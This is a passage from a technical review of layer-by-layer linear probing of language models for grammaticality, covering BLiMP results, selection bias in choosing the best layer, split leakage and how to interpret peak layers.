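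The selected coordinates came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last one, whereas ordinary probes do best in the middle layers. Both results can be true because an ordinary probe combines thousands of coordinates, while a sparse probe needs coordinates that are useful almost on their own. The last layer may have more of those, even if its total signal is weaker. But the high concentration there is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layer has lost most information about grammaticality.

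These profiles describe how well each layer separates ordinary text from scrambled text. Wang and colleagues give no profile for BLiMP, so different layers could do best on agreement errors or misplaced reflexives.

### The rise and slight fall in GPT-2 XL

For BLiMP itself, the most detailed layer-by-layer results come from older work on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model. He et al. trained separate probes for each BLiMP dataset on the last token's hidden state at each layer, and averaged the F1 scores over ten-fold cross-validation. The results cover the 41 datasets that could not be solved using averaged word vectors.

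Performance rose gradually over the first third of the layers. It then stayed high to the end, with a slight downward trend.

To compare different kinds of error, He and colleagues measured how deep into the network the probe had to go before it was nearly as good as it would ever be. They defined this depth as the first layer ℓ at which

F1(ℓ) ≥ 0.99 · (highest F1 at any layer)

When the F1 curve is flat across layers, the exact position of its peak depends largely on noise, so the first layer to come close to the peak is a more stable measure. For a dataset whose F1 peaks at 0.95, this is the first layer where F1 passes 0.94.

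| Kind of error | Examples | Approximate depth | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Which is John fixing bikes?" | 14 layers | 0.29 |
| Morphology | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." | 16 layers | 0.33 |
| Syntax-semantics interface | "The truck has ever tipped over." | 20 layers | 0.42 |

The order was the same when He and colleagues replaced 99% with other thresholds. They conclude that syntax is easier for the model than morphology, and that the interface between syntax and semantics is hardest.

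The gap between syntax and morphology is only two layers, and it depends on how BLiMP sorts the constructions. BLiMP counts subject-verb agreement as morphology, although the model has to find the verb's subject to get it right. The error in "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is that "boast" does not take this kind of object, yet it counts as syntax. Word cues may also matter, because He and colleagues removed only the datasets on which word averages scored above 0.9. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical but becomes ungrammatical if "that" replaces "what", so a probe that relies on that one word could score well in an early layer. The later rise for the interface is more convincing because the gap is larger.

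He and colleagues also report that more complex sentences need more layers. Across the 41 datasets, the depth measure had a correlation of 0.58 with sentence complexity, so complexity accounts for about a third of the variation in depth. However, they defined complexity as the depth of the sentence's syntax tree divided by the number of words. A three-word sentence with a tree two levels deep scores 0.67, while a 15-word sentence with a tree six levels deep scores 0.40. It is therefore doubtful that this ratio measures what most people would call complexity.

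When they trained probes on attention patterns instead of hidden states, the gradual rise disappeared. An attention pattern records how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Scores for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, rose and fell from layer to layer. One would expect this difference, because the residual stream carries a hidden state's contents forward from layer to layer, whereas each layer computes its attention patterns anew.

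### Grammar before meaning in larger models

The same method gave similar results on larger models. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Besides BLiMP, the study used pairs that differ in meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". It reported the layer with the highest score and a saturation layer, the first to reach 95% of that score.

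In all six models, both layers generally came later for meaning than for grammar. This finding is stronger because the probes were much weaker on meaning, and defining saturation as 95% of the peak score tends to make weaker tasks saturate sooner. Guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5 on these balanced pairs. If a grammar task peaks at 0.97, 95% of the peak is 0.92, which is 90% of the way from guessing to the probe's best score. If a meaning task peaks at 0.70 (an invented figure), 95% of the peak is 0.665, which is only 83% of the way.

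Probe performance differed very little between the base and chat versions of a model at any layer. It saturated in fewer layers for Llama-3 than for Llama-2 on meaning, but not clearly so on grammar.

The fall at the end was small by this measure too. At the last layer, the probes still averaged about 97% on BLiMP's syntax errors. The researchers had adjusted their scores using a control probe that they trained on random vectors, one fixed vector per sentence. If *r* is the control's F1, the adjusted score is

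F1 · 2(1 − *r*)

An *r* of 0.5 leaves the score unchanged, and an *r* of 0.6 cuts it by a fifth. Random vectors contain no information about grammar at any layer, so the adjustment can lower a whole curve but should hardly change its shape.

The choice of token can greatly affect a profile. On the ellipsis sentences, the probe already did well at layer 0, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first transformer layer. In these models, a full stop has the same layer 0 vector in every sentence, so it carries no information about the words before it, and a probe on it would have started at chance. The probe must have used a different final token, probably the last word. Some of the paper's example sentences lack a final full stop, though others have one. In ellipsis pairs, the last word often shows which sentence is grammatical, because the grammatical one ends in "a few"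 and the ungrammatical one in "a few important".

### Finding the wrong word

The profiles so far concern whole sentences. Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained probes on the harder task of classifying whether each word was a subject-verb agreement error. They trained a linear probe at each of 12 layers on 1,936 sentences from essays by English learners, after correcting all other errors. They then tested the probes on simple template sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smile".

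The table gives F1 scores at selected layers. Marking every verb as wrong would score 0.43. XLNet appears twice because Davis and colleagues ran it once with each word using the whole sentence as context and once with each word using only the words before it.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 9 (0.95) |
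| BERT | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 12 (0.89) |
| RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5 (0.80) |
| XLNet, two-way | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 6 (0.59) |
| XLNet, one-way | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3 (0.48) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 6 (0.45) |

These models have the same number of layers and were probed on the same task, but their layer-by-layer results differ widely. Probe performance on BERT improves right up to the last layer. On RoBERTa, which has a very similar design, it peaks at layer 5. The probes on GPT-2 and one-way XLNet barely beat the baseline at any layer and are well below it by the last layer.

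The best layer changed less than the best score when Davis and colleagues trained the probes on corrected Wikipedia sentences instead. ELECTRA's best layer moved from 9 to 10 and the other models' best layers did not change, but BERT's best score fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The shape of each curve was also broadly similar across constructions, from simple agreement to agreement across a relative clause.

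Davis and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not linearly encode enough information to detect these errors, which seems too strong given later results. Li and Kim did detect errors at the position of the incorrect word in the last layer of the same small GPT-2, where Davis and colleagues report an F1 of 0.25. Li and Kim's criterion for success was lenient, but a probe needs some signal to meet it. The low F1 may partly come from the cut-off for marking a word as an error. A probe trained on essays, in which nearly every word is correct, marks few words as errors. If it misses most errors, its F1 is low even if it gives incorrect verbs somewhat higher error scores than correct ones.

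### What the wider literature reports

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where in the model they worked best, most often in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues stress that these studies usually describe the middle layers as encoding syntax more strongly than other layers, not as the only layers that encode it.

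The peaks that Wang and colleagues found fit this pattern and are new evidence for it, since the review covers only work published up to July 2025. But the count of 56 probably overstates the amount of independent evidence. About 30% of the results in the review's database concern BERT, and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants, so many of the studies may be measuring the same few networks. The studies also probe for many different things, such as parts of speech and the links between words in a parse, and few of these amount to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A count of best layers also gives the same weight to a sharp peak as to a nearly flat curve. Graichen and colleagues note that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies across studies.

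### Why performance rises

At least part of the rise follows from how a transformer works. The vector for a full stop initially contains no information about the words before it, so a probe at that position has to start near chance and improve as attention brings in context.

In GPT-2 XL the rise takes about 16 layers, too many to be explained only by moving information between tokens. Attention at the verb could in principle pick up the subject's number in one layer, and attention at the full stop could pick up the mismatch in the next. The model presumably also needs several layers to work out which noun is the subject. He and colleagues suggest something similar: early layers capture simple features, and later layers build more complex features out of them. Their only test of this is the correlation with sentence complexity, which has the weakness described above.

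Davis and colleagues' BERT probes score close to the baseline in layers 1 to 5 and much higher from layer 8 on. They interpret this pattern using an experiment by Karim Lasri and co-workers, who removed the information about singular and plural from the hidden states of nouns, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model could still make the verb agree. Removal impaired agreement up to about layer 8 but not afterwards, which suggests that by then the verb's own hidden state had received the number of the subject.

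This is good evidence about one kind of error in one family of models. RoBERTa's probes improve at earlier layers, and Davis and colleagues suggest that the transfer may also happen earlier in that model, but they did not check. The experiment also doesn't cover the second step, from the wrong verb to the full stop. If that step takes extra layers, a probe at the verb should improve at an earlier layer than a probe at the full stop of the same sentence. Li and Kim measured both positions, but only at the last layer. Davis and colleagues measured every layer, but tested only which word was wrong. An easy way to find out would be to probe for acceptability at both positions in every layer.

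### Why performance falls

The usual explanation for the drop in probe performance is that the last layers prepare the model's prediction of the next word, and information about an earlier agreement error helps little with that prediction. For GPT-2 XL, He et al. propose that grammatical information becomes implicit in the late layers, or that more complex patterns overshadow it.

The study of Llama and Qwen offers some visual support. For each minimal pair, He and colleagues subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's, then plotted the differences so that similar ones lie close together. In Llama-2-7B, the differences looked scattered in the early layers. By layer 16 they had formed distinct clusters for syntax, morphology and the interface with semantics, and in the final layer the clusters dissolved. The researchers take this as a sign that the final layer is tuned to predicting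 the next word. The evidence is weak, because a probe for grammaticality in general does not need errors to be grouped by kind. BLiMP's templates could also produce such clusters on their own, because pairs from one template differ in similar ways.

The results of Davis and colleagues only partly support the idea that learning to predict the next word makes probes worse in the late layers. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word and shows this decline, but so does XLNet, whichever way it is run, and it learned to predict the words of a text in random orders. ELECTRA learned to spot words that another model had swapped in, which is close to error detection, and its probes stay near their best to the end. BERT and RoBERTa both learned mainly to fill in hidden words, yet one peaks at the last layer and the other at the fifth. ELECTRA's curve also has much the same shape as BERT's, which led Davis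 and colleagues to suggest that the training objective may not matter much. The models also differ in their training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different objectives and compare their layer-by-layer probe scores. None of these studies did so, so the explanation for the fall is plausible but largely untested. Graichen and colleagues likewise find that researchers still understand little about why syntactic representations arise where they do. A linear probe's score might also fall only because late layers store the same information in a different format.

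### Why profiles are hard to compare

Small differences in method can move a peak by several layers, so a common depth is hard to identify by comparing the peaks from all these studies.

The simplest problem is that layers can be numbered in two ways. Some researchers count the token vectors before the first transformer layer as layer 0, while programmers often start with the first transformer layer as layer 0. If Wang and colleagues numbered the first transformer layer 0, the best layer of Llama-3.2-1B is the eleventh, and its relative depth is 0.69 instead of 0.63. In a 42-layer model, the same shift would change the relative depth by only 0.02.

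The layer a study reports also depends on how it summarizes the curve. BERT's probes in the table above score highest at layer 12, the last layer, but they first reach 90% of that score at layer 9. One researcher could report that BERT encodes agreement errors best at the end, and another that most of the information is present three-quarters of the way through the network. A result such as "14 layers for syntax" in GPT-2 XL describes where the curve gets close to its maximum, so it should come earlier than the kind of best layer that Wang and colleagues report.

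The change in performance from layer to layer also depends on the metric. F1, unlike AUC, depends on the probe's cut-off. If the cut-off fits the test sentences badly at some layers, F1 will dip there even if AUC stays level. When scores are close to their maximum, as they probably are for scrambled sentences, a large difference in how cleanly two layers separate the classes may change the score only in the third decimal place.

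How performance changes across layers also depends on the task. A probe trained and tested on one BLiMP dataset can use any cue in that dataset, including single words, which are available from the first layers, so its performance tends to rise early and stay high. A probe that has to generalize to new kinds of error needs information that different errors share, which may become available later and in fewer layers. Wang and colleagues could check this with their trained probes by scoring the probe from every layer on both BLiMP and scrambled sentences.

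## How is the layer chosen, and does the choice inflate the score?

Although Wang and colleagues trained probes at every layer, they report benchmark results for only one layer per model. They chose it using only the ordinary and scrambled sentences:

1. Put 80% of the sentences in a training set and 20% in a validation set.
2. At each layer, fit eight logistic probes on the training set, one for each penalty α = 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
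3. Compute each probe's AUC on the validation set and keep the best of the eight.
4. Compare the remaining probes, one per layer, and keep the one with the highest validation AUC.
5. Apply that probe to BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym without further training.

For a model with 32 layers, this means fitting 256 probes and keeping one. The selected probe usually scored highest partly by chance, so its validation AUC tends to be higher than its AUC would be on new sentences of the same kind. This difference is called selection bias.

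### Other ways to choose a layer

Researchers use several other rules. They differ mainly in which data decide the layer, and this determines which scores the choice can inflate.

| Rule | What decides the layer | Does selection inflate the reported score? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer, such as the last | A decision made in advance | No |
| Fixed relative depth | Results on earlier tasks | Not on new tasks |
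| Best validation score | The validation set | Only the validation score |
| Earliest layer at the cross-validated maximum | The training set | Only the cross-validated score |
| Held-out selection within folds | The other folds | Very little |
| All layers combined | No choice of layer | No |
| Best test score | The test set | Yes |

Li and Kim always use the last layer. This rules out selection bias, but the last layer may be a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes to detect social bias in text at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In the harder of its two settings, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer had an AUC 0.009 to 0.060 higher. No other fixed layer would have been reliably good either, because the best depth varied with the model and the kind of bias. In five of eight combinations it was layer 1 or 2, probably because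 single words reveal this kind of bias.

Choosing the layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth lets the same rule apply to models of different sizes. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, recommend 60% of the depth for language models. They tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or topic, and averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each text.

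Odonnat and colleagues' recommendation of 60% depth does not carry over well to grammaticality probes. It concerns the normalised vectors that enter a layer's feed-forward network, which gave an average accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than the last layer's hidden states. Ordinary hidden states at 60% depth gained only about 0.5 points on average, and in Llama-3.2-1B they were 1.1 points worse than the last layer. They also chose 60% by averaging the depths with the best test accuracy on the same 24 tasks, so the reported gains may be slightly inflated. Five of the six layers that Wang and colleagues selected are shallower than 60%.

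When several layers tie for the best score, the selection rule needs a way to break the tie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest AUC in five-fold cross-validation on the training data. In its deception experiment, the AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. The rule picks layer 12, but these scores give no reason to prefer it to layer 13 and very little reason to prefer it to layer 18.

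Held-out selection within folds uses one data set both to choose the layer and to score it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used it for probes that recover facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They divided the data into three folds, A, B and C, and probed 12 layers. They picked the layer with the best average accuracy on B and C, then recorded that layer's accuracy on A. They repeated this with B and then C held out, and averaged the three recorded accuracies.

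A little information still leaks. The accuracy on fold B comes from a probe trained on A and C, so fold A slightly influences which layer is chosen for its own score. Fully nested cross-validation prevents this by setting A aside, choosing the layer by a second round of cross-validation within B and C, and only then testing on A. This takes more compute because it requires training many more probes.

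Another option is to avoid choosing one layer. Wang and colleagues did this with sparse probes that draw on coordinates from all layers. To detect a model's false statements, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) combines the five layers that do best in cross-validation. This worked better than every fixed rule tested, and using three or seven layers changed the result by at most 0.002. Combining layers suits a practical detector but gives little information about any single layer.

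The riskiest rule is to test every layer and report the best test score. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had just read text containing a hidden malicious instruction. For each of eight models, they report the layer with the highest AUC on the strictest test set, and they call the choice descriptive. The resulting AUCs, from 0.934 to 0.979, measure the signal at its strongest layer, but they slightly overestimate how well the probes would do on new data.

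### How large can selection bias be?

Suppose there are *L* layers with one probe each. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be the AUC that probe *i* would have on an unlimited supply of sentences like those in the validation set. The measured AUC is

*X*<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ε<sub>i</sub> is noise from the particular sentences in the validation set. Assume that this noise is normal with mean zero and standard error *s*. If probe *k* has the highest measured AUC, the selection bias is the expected value of ε<sub>k</sub>. This cannot exceed the expected value of the largest ε, so a bound on the largest ε also limits the bias.

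For any positive number *t*,

e<sup>*t* · E[max ε]</sup> ≤ E[e<sup>*t* · max ε</sup>] ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> E[e<sup>*t*ε<sub>i</sub></sup>] = *L* · e<sup>*t*²*s*²/2</sup>

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. The last uses the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

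E[max ε] ≤ (ln *L*)/*t* + *t* *s*²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *L*)/*s*, which yields

selection bias ≤ *s* · √(2 ln *L*)

For 32 layers the square root is 2.63. The standard errors in the table come from Hanley and McNeil's formula, with an AUC of 0.9. The fourth column gives the expected bias, about 2.07 standard errors, if all layers are equally good and their errors are independent. The last column gives the expected bias if the errors of any two layers instead have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure).

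| Sentences per class | Standard error *s* | Upper bound on the bias | Expected, independent errors | Expected, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

With 100 sentences per class, selection could turn a true AUC of 0.90 into a reported 0.95, but with 10,000 per class it hardly affects the score. The number of layers matters much less than the number of sentences. Going from 32 layers to 64 raises the bound on the inflation by only 10%, and counting all 256 combinations of layer and penalty instead of the 32 layers raises it by about a quarter.

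Correlation matters because only differences between layers can change the winner. All the probes are scored on the same sentences, and an unusually easy validation set raises every score at once. One can write each error as a shared part plus a part specific to the layer:

ε<sub>i</sub> = *s* · (√ρ · *z*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − ρ) · *z*<sub>i</sub>)

Here ρ is the correlation, and *z*<sub>0</sub> and all the *z*<sub>i</sub> are independent standard normal variables. The shared part *z*<sub>0</sub> averages zero and doesn't affect which layer scores highest, so only the specific part contributes to selection bias. The bias is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is 0.32 when ρ = 0.9. High correlations are likely because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to misclassify the same sentences.

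The bias also shrinks when some layers are clearly worse than others. If only ten of the 32 layers have a realistic chance of scoring highest, the bias is about the same as if the choice were among ten.

These figures cover only the noise from drawing a limited number of independent sentences. Dong and colleagues chose the layer for GLM-5.2, a 78-layer language model, on a test set of 22,691 cases. If those cases were independent, the same formula would limit the bias to about 0.006. But they come from only 16 combinations of task, attack and instructions, so they contain less information than the same number of independent cases, and the real limit is higher.

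### How much optimism have researchers measured?

Acharya and colleagues found that the highest accuracy at any layer exceeded the accuracy from held-out selection by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This agrees well with the theory. Each task had 800 examples, so an accuracy of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.014, and the bound for 12 layers would be 0.032.

They had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the gap exceeded 0.03 and grew with model depth. Those runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version probes 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, a sensible precaution in any study that compares best layers across models of different depth.

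The 0.019 gap they measured combines two effects. The highest score overstates its layer's true performance, which is selection bias. But the layer picked on held-out data may also be worse than the best one, which widens the gap without inflating any score. The gap therefore probably overstates the selection bias, although the small leak between folds narrows it.

Other studies of language models found similarly small effects. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used a nested check and found inflation of 0.010 or less. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose layers on validation data and rechecked 12 models on a separate test split. The test score was lower than the validation score in nine of them, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 4.3% of the score. The three best layers differed in score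 by less than 0.015, so choosing the wrong one of them would have made little difference.

The effect can be much larger elsewhere. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by as much as 0.191. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when it was chosen on validation data. EEG data sets often include few people, which may explain why the scores were unstable.

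One of those nine cases separates the two effects. The best intermediate layer on the test set was only 0.006 better than the output, so there was little inflation to remove. The layer chosen on the validation set was 0.139 worse than the output. Most of that drop must come from choosing the wrong layer on the validation set.

### Are the benchmark scores inflated?

Wang and colleagues fixed the layer and the penalty before testing on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, so their benchmark scores do not have this selection bias. Any luck that helped a layer in validation would not carry over to a benchmark with different sentences. If anything, the benchmark scores are lower than they could be, because another layer might have done better.

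This holds for the choices in the published procedure. Trying several kinds of corruption and keeping the one with the best BLiMP results would also be selection on the benchmark, but nothing in the paper suggests the researchers did this.

Two of their secondary results do involve the sentences used to choose the layer. One compares the selected probes with string probability on the validation set. The other tests BLiMP-trained probes on scrambled text, using the layers already selected on that kind of text. The inflation should be tiny in both cases. The validation set has close to 10,000 sentences per class, so an AUC of 0.99 would have a standard error of about 0.0007. Even with 256 candidates, the bound on the inflation is only 0.002.

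Selection bias from choosing the layer therefore does not contribute to the probe's advantage over string probability. On BLiMP, that advantage is at least 0.10 in every model.

### The best layer for scrambled text may not be the best for BLiMP

Choosing the layer that best separates ordinary from scrambled text avoids inflating the score, but that layer may not be the best for detecting the subtle errors in BLiMP.

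The risk is greater if many layers have a validation AUC close to 1, because the choice then depends on differences in the third decimal place. In an invented example, layer 11 scores 0.995 on scrambled text and 0.76 on BLiMP, while layer 16 scores 0.994 and 0.79. The procedure picks layer 11, which gains 0.001 on scrambled text, which nobody needs a probe to detect, but loses 0.03 on BLiMP. With 10,000 sentences per class, the gain may even be statistically significant. A larger validation set would make the choice more stable, but the choice would still be based on scrambled text.

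Studies of other properties have found this kind of mismatch. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, layer choice hardly mattered in the easier setting, where the AUC was close to 1 at every depth, and only the harder setting showed which layers were better. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Most layers did about equally well on data like the training data. On different data, the early and final layers did much worse while the middle ones held up, and the gap grew as the data became less like the training data.

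The best depth can also change with the test data. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on image models using ordinary photographs, then tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. The best depth shifted towards earlier layers as the corruption got worse.

These results are partly reassuring for Wang and colleagues, whose selected layers are all in the middle of the network, where probes seem to work best on unfamiliar data. But the loss could differ from model to model. The probe on OLMo-3-7B is the weakest of the six on BLiMP, possibly because the selected layer happens to work poorly on that benchmark. The model may instead represent grammaticality less clearly, and we can't tell which explanation is right without BLiMP scores for the other layers.

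Choosing the layer on BLiMP and reporting the score on the same sentences would bring selection bias back. With 32 layers, the score would overstate performance on new sentences from the same templates by at most about 0.003. It could overstate performance on English grammar in general by far more, because BLiMP covers only 12 phenomena and the average AUC has a standard error of about 0.027 across them. That standard error raises the bound to 0.07, though the actual bias would be well below that because the layers are correlated.

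A fairer method would hold out one phenomenon at a time. For each of the 12, researchers would choose the layer with the best average AUC on the other 11 and record its AUC on the one held out. The average of these 12 results would show how well a layer chosen for real grammatical errors works on a new type of error. Subtracting the published score from this average would show how much choosing the layer on scrambled validation text had lowered the score. The same probes, trained on scrambled text, could be used.

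*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) follows a similar principle for probes that predict whether a program is correct. For familiar problems, it chooses the layer using four-fifths of them and computes the score on the remaining fifth, over 20 random splits. For unfamiliar data, it keeps the layer chosen on the familiar problems, so the score measures how well the probe would work for a user who has no labelled examples of the new kind of data.

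### Did corrupted copies cross the split?

Every ungrammatical training sentence is a corrupted copy of a grammatical one, so it matters how the sentences were divided. Wang and colleagues write that their corruption procedure returns each copy paired with its original, but they don't say whether they kept the pairs together when they split the data. Their public code should show whether they did.

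If they divided the sentences at random without regard to pairs, 80% of the validation sentences had their partner in the training set. Leakage of this kind usually inflates scores. Acharya and colleagues saw this in an early version of their work, which used only about 100 words. With random splits, a probe identified the most frequent letter of a word with 1.000 accuracy, because the same words appeared in training and it could memorise their answers. When they kept each word on one side of the split, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always giving the most common answer. The small number of words also left the probe too little to learn from. With 6,000 words and the same strict split, accuracy was 0.845.

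With corrupted copies, splitting a pair between the training and validation sets should instead make the validation AUC slightly too low, because the two sentences have opposite labels. Suppose "They had to do it" is in the training set, labelled grammatical, and "They had to Krenz do it" is in the validation set. Their hidden states are probably similar, so a probe that has memorised the first sentence will tend to wrongly give the second a high score too.

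They could also affect the choice of layer and penalty. Memorising would lower a probe's score more than it should, which would favour stronger penalties and layers where the topic of a sentence is less prominent. The effect is probably small, because these probes have about 20 training sentences per weight and cannot memorise much.

The same reasoning applies when Li and Kim fit and test a probe on one dataset. They draw 1,600 of its 2,000 sentences at random for fitting, so most of the 400 test sentences have their partner among the 1,600. This should lower their accuracy only slightly, because each fitting sentence makes up only 1/800 of a class mean. It does not affect tests on a different dataset.

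The order of the sentences is also worth checking in the code. Wang and colleagues applied insertion to the first third of their sentences, deletion to the second and word shuffling to the last. If the code took the final 20% of this list without randomizing the order first, shuffling would be the only corruption in the validation set, and they would have chosen the layer that best detects shuffled words. This is unlikely, because most standard tools randomize the order by default.

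Neither problem would inflate the benchmark results, because no BLiMP, CoLA or SyntaxGym sentence took part in the split.

### A sound way to report the result

The first step is to split the data so that both members of a pair fall on the same side, as in the cross-validation of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. If the goal is to generalise to new constructions, all sentences from one template should also stay on the same side.

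Researchers should publish the probe's score at every layer as a number, for the validation set and for every benchmark. Publishing the benchmark scores doesn't inflate the headline score as long as researchers don't use them to choose its layer. These scores let readers see whether the selected layer was a good one and how much a different layer would have changed the result. Each score needs a confidence interval, and for BLiMP the interval should come from resampling whole constructions instead of single sentences.

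Researchers should compare layers with Hanley and McNeil's paired formula, because separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one layer is clearly better. Chance probably raised the best layer's score, so comparing every other layer with it is slightly biased against them. Researchers can address this by choosing the best layer on half of the validation set and making the comparisons on the other half. They should report all the layers that are not clearly worse than the best, which may span a long stretch of the network.

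It also helps to repeat the selection on resampled data and count how often each layer is chosen. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with nested cross-validation over 50 splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 splits, followed by layer 29 in 13, and other layers were chosen in the remaining 21. The scores of layer 30 and its neighbours were statistically indistinguishable. Reporting only that layer 30 is best would be accurate for that data set, but a new sample would more likely than not lead to a different choice.

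Researchers need either nested cross-validation or a test set that had no influence on any choice to compute the headline score. When nested cross-validation picks different layers in different splits, its score measures the whole procedure, including the search for a layer, rather than any one layer. Also reporting the score of one layer fixed in advance, such as the middle one, would show how much the search raised the score. It would also make studies easier to compare, since Li and Kim report results from different depths than Wang and colleagues do.

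## Does the best-scoring layer show where the model encodes syntax?

It is tempting to read a layer profile as a map of the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B does best at layer 11, so layer 11 seems to be where the model encodes syntax. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The probe's AUC is highest at layer *k*.
2. The layer with the highest AUC is where the information is.
3. The information is syntax.
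4. So the model encodes syntax at layer *k*.

Wang and colleagues say only that the middle layers generally perform best and that the signal is spread across most layers. They do not conclude that the best-scoring layer is where the model encodes syntax. But others have drawn that kind of conclusion about other properties. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Because such probes do best in the middle layers, it concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle processing steps.

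### A peak on a flat curve

When many layers score almost equally well, the highest score doesn't single out one layer, and a new sample of sentences could easily change which layer scores highest. The best layer can also differ between models of the same design. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained identical probes on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One task was to find a word's head, the word it depends on grammatically (in "The mouse moves", the head of "mouse" is "moves"). The best layer for this task ranged from layer 5 to layer 9 across the models.

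Researchers can avoid this problem by naming a range of layers instead of a single one. The other steps in the argument are harder to fix.

### Information that was already there

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what one layer adds may remain readable many layers later. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives this as a reason not to equate the layer where a probe is most accurate with the layer where the model forms a concept.

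The peak can even come well after the model has finished the relevant work. If a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that layer 6 completes the grammaticality signal with *d* = 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Layers 7 to 11 contribute nothing about grammar, but they happen to cancel some unrelated variation along the probe's direction, which shrinks the standard deviation by a fifth. Now *d* is 2.5 and the AUC is 0.96. The profile peaks at layer 11, five layers after the model stopped working on grammar.

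Copying information between tokens causes a similar delay, because a probe on the full stop can detect an agreement error only after the model has copied information about it from the verb.

It is also unclear what it means for information to be "at" a layer. In the standard mathematical sense, a hidden state can't contain more information about grammaticality than the sentence does, because the model computes the hidden state from the sentence. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this to encryption. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same amount of information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text.

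They therefore measure usable information, which depends on the family of probes V that one allows. Let H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R) be the lowest average log penalty that any probe in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the representation R. Let H<sub>V</sub>(Y) be the same quantity when the probe sees nothing. Then

usable information = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R)

Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can rise as the model processes a sentence, because processing can make a property easier to read. A layer profile similarly measures how easily one kind of probe can read grammaticality at each layer.

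### Measuring what a layer adds

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to separate what a layer contributes from what was available at the start. They train one probe on a baseline representation B, usually the word's vector at layer 0, and another on B joined with the hidden state *h*:

conditional score = performance on [B, *h*] − performance on B alone

A hidden state's score measures only the information it adds to the baseline, so a later layer doesn't score lower for dropping information that the baseline still supplies.

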